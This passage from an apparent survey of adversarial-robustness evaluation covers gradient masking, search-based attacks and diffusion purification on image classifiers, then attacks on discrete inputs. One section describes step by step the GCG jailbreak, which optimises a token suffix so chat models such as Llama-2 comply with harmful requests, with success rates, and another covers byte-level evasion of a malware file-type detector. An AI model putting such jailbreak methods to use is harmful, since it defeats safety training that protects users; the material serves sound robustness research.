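Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, partly with a search-based attack. They tested four defences, using SPSA on two and gradients on the other two:

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | New attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | About 10% |
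| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | Gradients through the whole defence | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradients with new random patterns at each step | About 1% |

JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no useful derivative. In the original kind of test, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the undefended network and hopes they still work after compression. SPSA doesn't need the derivative because it treats the compression and the network as one model and uses only that model's outputs. The same approach works on PixelDefend, whose designers had thought a gradient-based attack on the full defence impractical because of vanishing gradients.

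The other two defences already had usable gradients. The earlier attack on the denoising defence had left out the denoiser, and the attack on random resizing had averaged over 21 fixed patterns. An adversarial example can fit those 21 patterns closely and still fail on a new one. Uesato and colleagues drew new patterns during the attack, which is the same idea as EOT.

So search wasn't the only way to break any of the four defences. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to break PixelDefend and a group of input transformations that included JPEG compression. Their 9% on PixelDefend is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues found with SPSA, although the two teams may have tested different versions of the defence. SPSA takes far more forward passes than BPDA, but it only requires the tester to run the defence, whereas BPDA requires a good guess at a stand-in.

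A gradient-based attack can also fail because its loss ignores part of the defence. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns a low probability. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples built without regard to the detector. When they added the generative model's score to the attack's loss, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable, the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

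### Square Attack on masked networks

Nobody designed a mask into the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Yet when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2 changes instead, PGD did badly. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. The search-based attacks had up to 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Kind | Robust accuracy |
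|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | Gradient-based | 69.2% |
| PGD, 10 runs | Gradient-based | 51.3% |
| PGD, 100 runs | Gradient-based | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | Search-based | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Search-based | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Search-based | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Search-based | 2.4% |

Square Attack's result shows that the network has almost no robustness at this budget, and that even 100 runs of PGD missed about a third of the adversarial examples. The network's designers hadn't trained it for ℓ2 changes, so the result doesn't contradict their ℓ∞ figure.

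SignHunter and SimBA don't follow the network's gradient either, and they did worse than a single run of PGD. SignHunter failed because it changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. An ℓ2 length of 2.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels is 2.5/√784, or about 0.09 per pixel, well below the 0.3 per pixel this network had learned to withstand. SimBA adds small steps in perpendicular directions, so a later step can't undo an earlier mistake. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack can concentrate the change by repeatedly taking the ℓ2 length used in one square of the image and moving it to another.

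Gradients can still help in attacking such networks, even though Square Attack succeeds without them. The boundary-following attack by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues relies on gradients, and it also did well under ℓ2 on an adversarially trained MNIST network.

With enough restarts, even PGD can break a masked network. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are two training methods that keep a network's logits similar or small. Other researchers had already broken them, but only by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared those results with a single run of Square Attack, which had a limit of 20,000 queries:

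| Network | ℓ∞ budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, many runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

"Many runs" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. PGD with restarts is slightly stronger on three of the four networks, but on MNIST it needs far more computation. If each run had only 100 steps, 10,000 runs would take a million forward passes and a million backward passes. A tester who ran PGD once on the MNIST networks would have concluded that both were fairly robust.

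Croce and Hein found a similar pattern on a CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. It classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, and the original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The search-based Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. One gradient-based attack in AutoAttack reduced it to 32.34%, and an untargeted version of the same attack reduced it to 31.27%. FAB didn't reduce accuracy at all. All four attacks together left 18.50%, so the gradient-based attacks succeeded on a few images where Square Attack had failed.

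### A defence that passed AutoAttack

AutoAttack often makes such mistakes less likely, but in 2024 a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" scored well on it and turned out to be weak. The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, passes them through a network, and combines the predictions of classifiers attached to several of the network's layers. It appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) at 8/255, without adversarial training.

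The defence seemed credible partly because its gradients appeared to be a reliable guide for changing the model's output. When an attacker started from a blank image and maximised the score for "cat", the image developed cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found two sources of gradient masking. One was random noise, which made the loss extremely spiky. Fixing the noise or averaging over it made the loss much smoother. The other was CrossMax, the rule for combining predictions. It rescales the layers' scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class.

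A small example suggests why this rule interferes with gradients. Suppose that after rescaling, five layers give a class the scores 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. CrossMax outputs −2. If the attacker raises the lowest score from −4 to −2.5, an average would rise by 0.3, but CrossMax still outputs −2, so the output doesn't show the attacker's progress.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built their adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that used the average, and then tested them on the real one. They combined this with EOT and other known techniques, adding them one at a time:

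| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The tests used only 100 images per dataset, but repeated runs typically varied by 2 to 4 points, far too little to explain a 50-point drop on CIFAR-10. Replacing CrossMax accounts for the largest single improvement on that dataset. None of the techniques was new in 2024. As Carlini and colleagues had argued five years earlier, a defence has to withstand attacks designed for it, and a good score on a standard set of attacks isn't enough.

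The first version of this re-evaluation ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the final change could be up to ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. In the corrected version, the researchers saved the finished images and used a separate program to check the results of their PGD attack against the original defence.

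### Diffusion models as a defence

Diffusion purification has raised the same questions again. This defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in the hope that the adversarial change will disappear along with the noise. An attacker has to deal with both a long chain of computations and randomness at every step. Storing all the intermediate values for a backward pass can also take more memory than a graphics card has.

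DiffPure, the best-known example, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its original evaluation, which used a low-memory approximation to the gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-test with full gradients and EOT that measured about 46.84%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, solved the memory problem with gradient checkpointing. Their attack saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step. During the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time, takes that step's derivative and discards the intermediate values. This gives the exact gradient with constant memory, but roughly doubles the running time. An ordinary backward pass through another purifier, based on an energy model, ran out of memory after 150 steps, while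 that defence uses 1,500.

On 510 CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues compared exact gradients with BPDA, using the identity as the stand-in. Both attacks used EOT with 20 samples:

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| A second diffusion purifier | 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purifier | 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA had exposed masking in 2018, but here it made the defences look much stronger than they are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. JPEG compression and simple blurring barely change an image, so the identity function's derivative can reasonably replace theirs. Diffusion purifiers change even unattacked images considerably, so the identity's derivative is a poor approximation of their real one.

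The energy-based purifier's designers had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues got 6.08% with their exact attack, but they ran it on a retrained version with smoother activation functions, so their figure doesn't directly measure the original network.

Exact gradients may still fail to guide an attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a limited attack on a diffusion purifier in which following the gradients worked about as well as adding random noise. A weaker version of the defence, with only nine diffusion steps, fell to 14.1% accuracy after 100 PGD iterations. The successful attack took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

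Sometimes the masking is in the tester's code. CLIPure, a 2025 defence, cleans an image by taking steps that lower an objective J, such as a measure of how unnatural the image looks. For a single number x and a step size η, one cleaning step and its derivative are

x̂ = x − ηJ′(x) and dx̂/dx = 1 − ηJ″(x)

If the software treats J′(x) as a constant during the backward pass, it drops the last term and returns a derivative of 1. With η = 0.5 and J″ = 3, the true derivative is −0.5, so the attack moves in the wrong direction. *TARO* (2026) calls this "accidental gradient masking" and reports that restoring the missing terms reduced the accuracy of two versions of CLIPure from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. *TARO* also proposes a competing defence, so its designers have a reason to want CLIPure to fail, but anyone with the code can check whether the adversarial examples work.

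Checking is harder when the defence is random, because an adversarial example may have worked only by luck. DiffAttack's designers reported that DiffPure had 46.88% accuracy under their attack. Du and colleagues re-tested the attack's examples, purifying each one 50 times and combining the predictions, and found 61.57% accuracy. An attack can therefore make a random defence look weaker than it is, which can't happen with a fixed classifier as long as the attack stays within its limits.

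Researchers also disagree about how much of the remaining robustness is due to randomness alone. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random values that the purifier would use, and concluded that these defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and have little ability to remove adversarial changes. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that EOT can give an attacker poor gradients, because the gradients cancel in the average when different purifications require opposite changes to the input. Their attack therefore concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

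That strategy makes sense if the attacker can try more than once. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object to tests that purify each adversarial example only once. They found that diffusion purification collapses when an attacker can resubmit the same image. Suppose an adversarial image gets past the purifier one time in five. A test that combines 50 purifications will almost certainly count the image as correctly classified, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

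## Can search-based attacks be trusted to reveal gradient masking?

A search can expose gradient masking by finding adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. Carlini and colleagues made this a standard test in their 2019 guide. An attacker who has the gradients also has everything a search uses, so gradient-based attacks should almost always do better, on average and image by image. They treat a better result from a search as strong evidence of masking.

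If a search-based attack breaks images that the gradient-based attack did not, the gradient-based test overestimated robustness by at least the share of such images. Finding few or no such images is harder to interpret, because the gradient-based attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples, or both attacks may have missed the same ones.

Average accuracy can also hide a problem. Suppose a gradient-based attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100, and a search breaks images 31 to 70. The search looks weaker because it leaves 60% accuracy, while the gradient-based attack leaves 50%. But the search breaks 20 images that the gradient-based attack misses, so the true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

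Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network passed this test. SPSA was weaker than PGD overall, and it succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. However, both attacks used the same margin as their objective and began near the original image, so a wide flat region could have stopped both. Uesato and colleagues called the result "far from conclusive" and also relied on other evidence, including the similar losses PGD reaches from different starting points.

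*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the same check. The strongest network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and SPSA rarely reached a lower margin than PGD on individual images. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the check mostly to classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the other types don't mask their gradients. That conclusion is too strong, because a weak search would have given the same result.

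### How much depends on the search

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) tested two search-based attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. SPSA reduced accuracy to 56.59% and Square Attack reduced it to 53.62%, so the paper used Square Attack for its other comparisons. Its SPSA attack used 128 samples per iteration, which for a CIFAR-10 image gives a gradient estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is at most about 0.2. The batch of 8,192 that Uesato and colleagues used gives about 0.85.

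A network trained with gradient clipping in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) had no robustness at 8/255, where AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. It still passed the test for gradient masking, because SPSA, a search-based attack, left 41% accuracy while PGD, a gradient-based attack, left 11.5%. SPSA also left 12% accuracy on an undefended network that PGD reduced to 0%, so SPSA was probably too weak to reveal much.

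Croce and Hein's results allow a larger check. They attacked 28 CIFAR-10 networks with non-random outputs, at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. Imagine a tester who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and used Square Attack to look for masking. On nine of the networks, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy more than 10 points above the figure for all four AutoAttack components together:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four attacks |
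|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, first network | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Pang, second network | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
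| Xiao | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack on seven of these nine networks and on none of the other 19. The two exceptions were Kim and Wang's network and the second one by Wang and Zhang, where the cross-entropy figures were too high by at least 22 and 29 points. An image-by-image comparison might have revealed the masking in both. The networks come from a short period and several share designers, so seven out of nine isn't a general detection rate.

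Even a small lead for a search-based attack deserves investigation, because the error in the gradient-based result may be much larger than the lead. On three of the networks, Square Attack was only 3 to 5 points better than the cross-entropy attack, but the robust accuracy measured with the cross-entropy attack was at least 28 to 43 points too high.

The search must also attack the defended model. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence that builds classifiers from several layers of an ordinary network and combines their rankings by a vote. The paper cited an SPSA test as evidence that the defence doesn't mask gradients, but SPSA had attacked the ordinary network's output without querying the vote. On ResNet-50, the defence correctly classified 71% of the images that had fooled the ordinary network. That result measures how well the adversarial examples transfer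 to the defence. The original test of the high-level guided denoiser similarly measured transfer, and the denoiser's true accuracy turned out to be 0%.

### Where Square Attack fell short

Square Attack's worst result in the AutoAttack study was on Chan and colleagues' network, where it left 71.43% accuracy. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left 0.53%, so Square Attack's failure did not affect the combined result. But FAB also failed on this network, so a tester who had run only FAB and Square Attack would have seen no sign of masking and reported 58% robust accuracy for a network that has almost none.

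For each component of AutoAttack, the next table shows the network on which it fell furthest behind the best single attack. It covers all 49 networks with non-random outputs:

| Component | Network | Accuracy it left | Best single attack | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Xiao | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 |
| FAB, targeted | Xiao | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | Chan | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.9 |
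| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 |

By this measure, Square Attack is less dependable than two of the three gradient-based components, but it is still useful because it tends to fail on different networks than they do. It exposed the masking on Pang's and Xiao's networks, while both versions of Auto-PGD worked on Chan's, leaving robust accuracy at 2.06% or less.

Square Attack did almost as badly on JEM-10, a classifier that takes ten random refinement steps before it labels an image. It left 79.32% accuracy, compared with 11.69% for Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein built the adversarial examples on JEM-0, a version in which randomness has little effect, using the ordinary attacks with five restarts, and then reused them on JEM-10. Their usual limit of 1,000 proposals for random models therefore doesn't explain the gap. On JEM-0 itself, Square Attack left 73.12% and Auto-PGD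 left 7.19%. That gap of 66 points is close to the 68 points on JEM-10, so most of the failure has little to do with randomness.

### Checks that don't need a search

Some failed attacks can be detected from their own results. Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the perturbation budget, ε. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise with ε, and it should eventually fall to the level of guessing. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so accuracy above guessing means that the attack has failed.

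Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations, which shouldn't make the attack more successful if it has converged. They also suggest plotting the loss for a single image, which should move mostly in the attacker's favour. Another check is to try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If these find adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the main attack needs to be improved. Carlini and colleagues describe their full checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect some useless defences to pass all of it.

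Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned some of these ideas into automatic tests for gradient-based attacks:

| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 |
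| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations contribute 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the model used to build it but not the real target |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change |

The first two tests come before the attack, because a full run is pointless if the gradients are useless. A staircase function would trigger the first test immediately. The fourth test would detect an attack that stops too early. If an attack has reduced its loss from 4 to 1 and the last ten iterations account for 0.05 of that reduction, or 1.7%, it should run longer.

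Silent success is a programming mistake, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The fix is to keep the best point the attack finds. Transfer failure and unconstrained failure are harder to correct because they require designing a better loss or a better stand-in for the defence. The transfer indicator would flag all the images behind the 71% figure in the SPSA test of REGroup. Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation can trigger none of the indicators and still overestimate robustness.

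### A differentiable front end that hid the gradients

A simple defence in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) shows how masking and randomness can defeat both gradient-based and search-based attacks. The researchers placed a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of around a millionth. The resulting model was as accurate as the original classifier on unaltered images and extremely resistant to gradient-based attacks.

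Nothing in the design suggested masking. The front end is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow. The researchers also looked for numerical errors and found none. They documented the masking but did not fully explain why this kind of training produces it.

They then combined three such models into an ensemble that chooses among them at random each time it runs. Their results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images separate the effects of the front end and the randomness. The last column gives the result of BPDA, which ignores the front end when it computes the gradient:

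| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | Not run |
| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | Not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

When a single model has a front end, comparing gradient-based and search-based attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, reveals the masking, since Square Attack succeeds on nearly every image where PGD fails. Choosing randomly among the models in an ensemble makes Square Attack fail even without a front end, while PGD still works. When random choice is combined with a front end, both attacks fail, although the ensemble has almost no robustness.

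Square Attack still did better than PGD on that last ensemble, by 15 points, so a careful tester would have noticed something. That warning nearly disappeared when Boytsov and colleagues started from classifiers that had already had some adversarial training. They ran the AutoAttack components one after another and recorded the accuracy that remained:

| CIFAR-10 model | No attack | After gradient-based attacks | After Square Attack | Examples built without the front end |
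|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Square Attack fooled the ensemble on only eight of the 500 images that had survived the gradient-based attacks. The last column gives the results of an adaptive attack. The front end barely changes an image, so the researchers built adversarial examples on the classifier alone and passed them to the full model. The gap between 90.8% and 18.2% is far too large to be sampling error in a test of this size.

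The AutoAttack software can make this mistake more likely. When it detects a randomized model, it prints a warning and suggests a special version of the test, which averages gradients but leaves out Square Attack, the only attack in the standard version that doesn't rely on gradients. Boytsov and colleagues add that a model can also be randomized by accident, for example if someone forgets to turn off dropout, which randomly disables units during training.

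Raising the perturbation budget did reveal gradient masking, because the measured accuracy of the models with front ends stayed above zero even at an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the largest possible.

### Why random outputs upset a search

Square Attack keeps a proposal only if its margin is the lowest so far. Random outputs make that comparison unreliable. Suppose the current image has a true margin of 0.50, each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new proposal would lower the true margin by 0.02. If the attack took one fresh reading of each image, the chance of recognising the improvement would be

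Φ(0.02 / (0.1 × √2)) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack would also accept an equally harmful proposal 44% of the time.

Comparing each proposal with the lowest reading so far makes the problem worse. After 100 proposals that change nothing, the lowest reading will typically be about 0.25 by luck alone. The helpful proposal, with a true margin of 0.48, then has only about a 1% chance of giving a lower reading. The attack stalls, and the proposals it accepts are mostly ones that happened to get a low reading. It may also stop too soon, since one wrong label ends the search even if the model would classify the same image correctly on the next try.

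Averaging reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of the number of readings. In this example, averaging 20 fresh readings per image raises the chance of a correct decision from 56% to 74%. Reaching 95% takes about 136 readings per image, so 5,000 proposals would need at least 680,000 queries.

Averaging gives a gradient-based attack more information than a search-based one, because one backward pass gives a slope for every pixel value, while a set of readings shows only whether to accept one proposed change. Boytsov and colleagues tested random ensembles of three different architectures, without front ends. PGD without averaging left accuracy at 64% to 67%, but AutoAttack with averaged gradients left it at 29% to 47%. Randomness alone therefore didn't protect these models from an attacker with useful gradients.

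Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, used this weakness as a defence by adding random noise to the class probabilities a model returns. On 100 ImageNet images, the success rate of an NES attack fell from 100% without noise to 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001, and to 2% with a variance of 0.01. They also let ZOO average 10, 50 or 100 readings and doubled its iterations, but its success rate didn't improve. A gradient-based attack recovered after averaging a few samples.

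Khan and colleagues' adaptations didn't include larger steps, which make estimated gradients less sensitive to noise, so their test doesn't rule out that a better search could break the defence. The defence may still be useful against outsiders with a limited number of queries.

Researchers are still developing defences of this kind. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds noise to each input, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) propose newer defences against score-based attacks. A score-based search is a poor test for masking in these cases, because the defences are designed to make it fail whether or not adversarial examples are common. For example, multiplying all the logits by a random positive number changes the scores with every query but never changes the label.

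A tester who controls the model can often get around this by turning off the randomness. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing every random choice to a single value, checking that the attacks succeed, and then gradually restoring the randomness. In Boytsov and colleagues' ResNet-18 ensemble, fixing the choice leaves a single classifier with its front end. PGD left this classifier with 88% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 1%.

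## What changes when the input is text or bytes instead of pixels?

PGD can move a pixel value by a fraction of a percent, recompute the gradient and move it again. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and an attacker can only replace one token with another. Each replacement is a large change, so the gradient, which predicts the effect of tiny changes, may not predict its effect accurately.

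The gradient exists because the model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and everything after that layer is differentiable. Suppose the current token has the embedding w_a, a possible replacement has w_v, and ∇L is the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If the loss were linear, the swap would change it by

ΔL ≈ (w_v − w_a) · ∇L

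One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap, or about 640,000 swaps with 20 positions to fill and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A forward pass gives the true loss, but for only one swap.

The estimates can be badly wrong, as a small example shows. Let the embedding be a single number u, with the current token at u = 0, and let the attacker try to lower the loss u² − u:

| Replacement token | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
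|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| B | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| E | −0.5 | +0.50 | +0.75 |

The gradient ranks A first, although A is the worst choice. Its prediction is accurate only for D, the token nearest the current one. The loss is lowest at u = 0.5, but no token has that embedding. C, the token closest to that point, is nearly as good here, but in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, the closest token may be far from it.

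Discrete inputs also need a different perturbation budget. The threat model usually limits how many tokens or bytes the attacker may add or change, instead of limiting a norm on pixel values.

### Gradients that draw up a shortlist

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced an attack that allows for these errors. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a hybrid of the two kinds of attack, since it uses gradients to choose which swaps to try and forward passes to choose among them. It adds a short run of tokens to a request and adjusts them to raise the probability that the model begins its answer in a chosen way. Each step works like this:

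1. Run one backward pass and, for each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best predicted effect.
2. Draw 512 single swaps at random from this shortlist.
3. Run a forward pass for each of the 512 and measure the true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

In the toy example, a shortlist of three would contain A, B and C, and forward passes would show that C is the best swap. A shortlist of two would contain only A and B, neither of which lowers the loss. GCG makes the best swap in its batch even if every candidate raises the loss, whereas Square Attack would keep the old input.

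For 20 tokens, the shortlist has 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests 512 of them, about a tenth. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which took 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes and only 500 backward passes. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the gradients account for well under 1% of the total. AutoAttack uses the equivalent of at most about 10,700 forward passes on a CIFAR-10 image, so GCG needs at least 24 times as many, each through a far larger network.

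Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. In one test, the attack had to make the model output a specific harmful string word for word. In another, they built a single suffix using 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The table gives the attack success rates, with 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps for every method:

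| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens, which is closer to what PGD does with pixels, and they almost always failed. AutoPrompt, from 2020, uses the same gradient estimate as GCG and the same number of forward passes. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all 20 positions. The rise in success rate on Vicuna, from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG, therefore comes from a better search.

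### How much the gradient adds

GCG checks its candidates with forward passes, so a good result doesn't show that the gradient was useful. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) argues that GCG uses large candidate sets because the gradient doesn't match the real effect of a token swap. It compares this gap to the mismatch between the surrogate's and target's gradients in a transfer attack.

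*May I have your Attention?* (2025), which examines defences for language models, tested whether the gradient helps by comparing GCG with a greedy search that picks its candidate swaps without guidance. With the same starting text and the same number of steps and candidates, GCG did not significantly outperform the unguided search.

How much the gradient helps depends on how common good swaps are, both overall and on its shortlist. If one possible swap in 1,000 lowers the loss, a batch of 512 random swaps has a 40% chance of containing at least one improvement. Drawing the batch from a gradient shortlist where one swap in 100 lowers the loss raises that chance to more than 99%. But if one possible swap in 50 lowers the loss, a random batch will almost always contain an improvement, and the shortlist can help only by offering better ones. The gradient adds nothing if good swaps are no more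 common on the shortlist than off it.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, relied less on the gradient but still used it. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and describe this task as "highly prone to local minima". Their method first builds text token by token using only forward passes, keeping the most promising versions. It then chooses with equal probability between gradient-guided swaps and swaps to which the language model assigns high probability. It consistently outperformed GCG, but the two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution. Their goal also differs from that of an attack.

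When the gradient helps, a rough estimate of it may be enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still chooses each swap by its true loss.

These results limit the use of one of the standard checks for gradient masking. If a search beats a gradient-based attack on images, that is strong evidence that the model masks its gradients. On text, a search can beat a gradient-based attack even when the model's gradients aren't masked, because a swap moves the input beyond the range where the gradient is accurate.

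### Changing bytes in a file

Files are discrete too. Each byte takes one of 256 values, and a careless change can stop the file from working. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to attack Magika, an open-source neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to choose a specialised malware scanner for each attachment, so misidentifying a malicious file could send it to a scanner that wasn't built to detect it. Magika's designers had never claimed it would withstand attacks.

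The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and the perturbation budget was the number of bytes changed. With full access to the model, and when files didn't have to keep working, the attack succeeded on 90% of them after changing five bytes. In a test on seven common formats where files did have to keep working, the attack needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90%. With no limit on the number of bytes, it always succeeded.

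Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this budget measures difficulty and doesn't describe a real constraint. People don't inspect a file's bytes, so an attacker can alter 1,000 of them as long as the malware still runs.

They also describe an attack that doesn't compute gradients. It picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best, but otherwise follows the same procedure, so comparing the two attacks isolates the gradient's contribution. They argue for using the gradient partly because testing more candidates per step helped only up to about 8,192. They attribute this limit to the gradient having already picked out the important bytes.

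That plateau is weak evidence, because a random search would level off too. There are 1,536 × 255 = 391,680 ways to change one byte, and the best of 8,192 random choices would rank about 48th among them on average. Testing more candidates could improve on that only slightly, with or without a gradient.

Attacks built on a different copy of the model succeeded less often. When the surrogate was a copy of Magika retrained from a new random start, 35% of attacks worked on the target with ten bytes changed. Building each attack on several retrained copies at once raised the rate considerably.

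They then designed a defence that scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key, needed 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate, and some of those successes may have been ordinary classification errors. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. It protects against transfer attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights or can make very many queries could still get past it.

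### Twelve defences for language models

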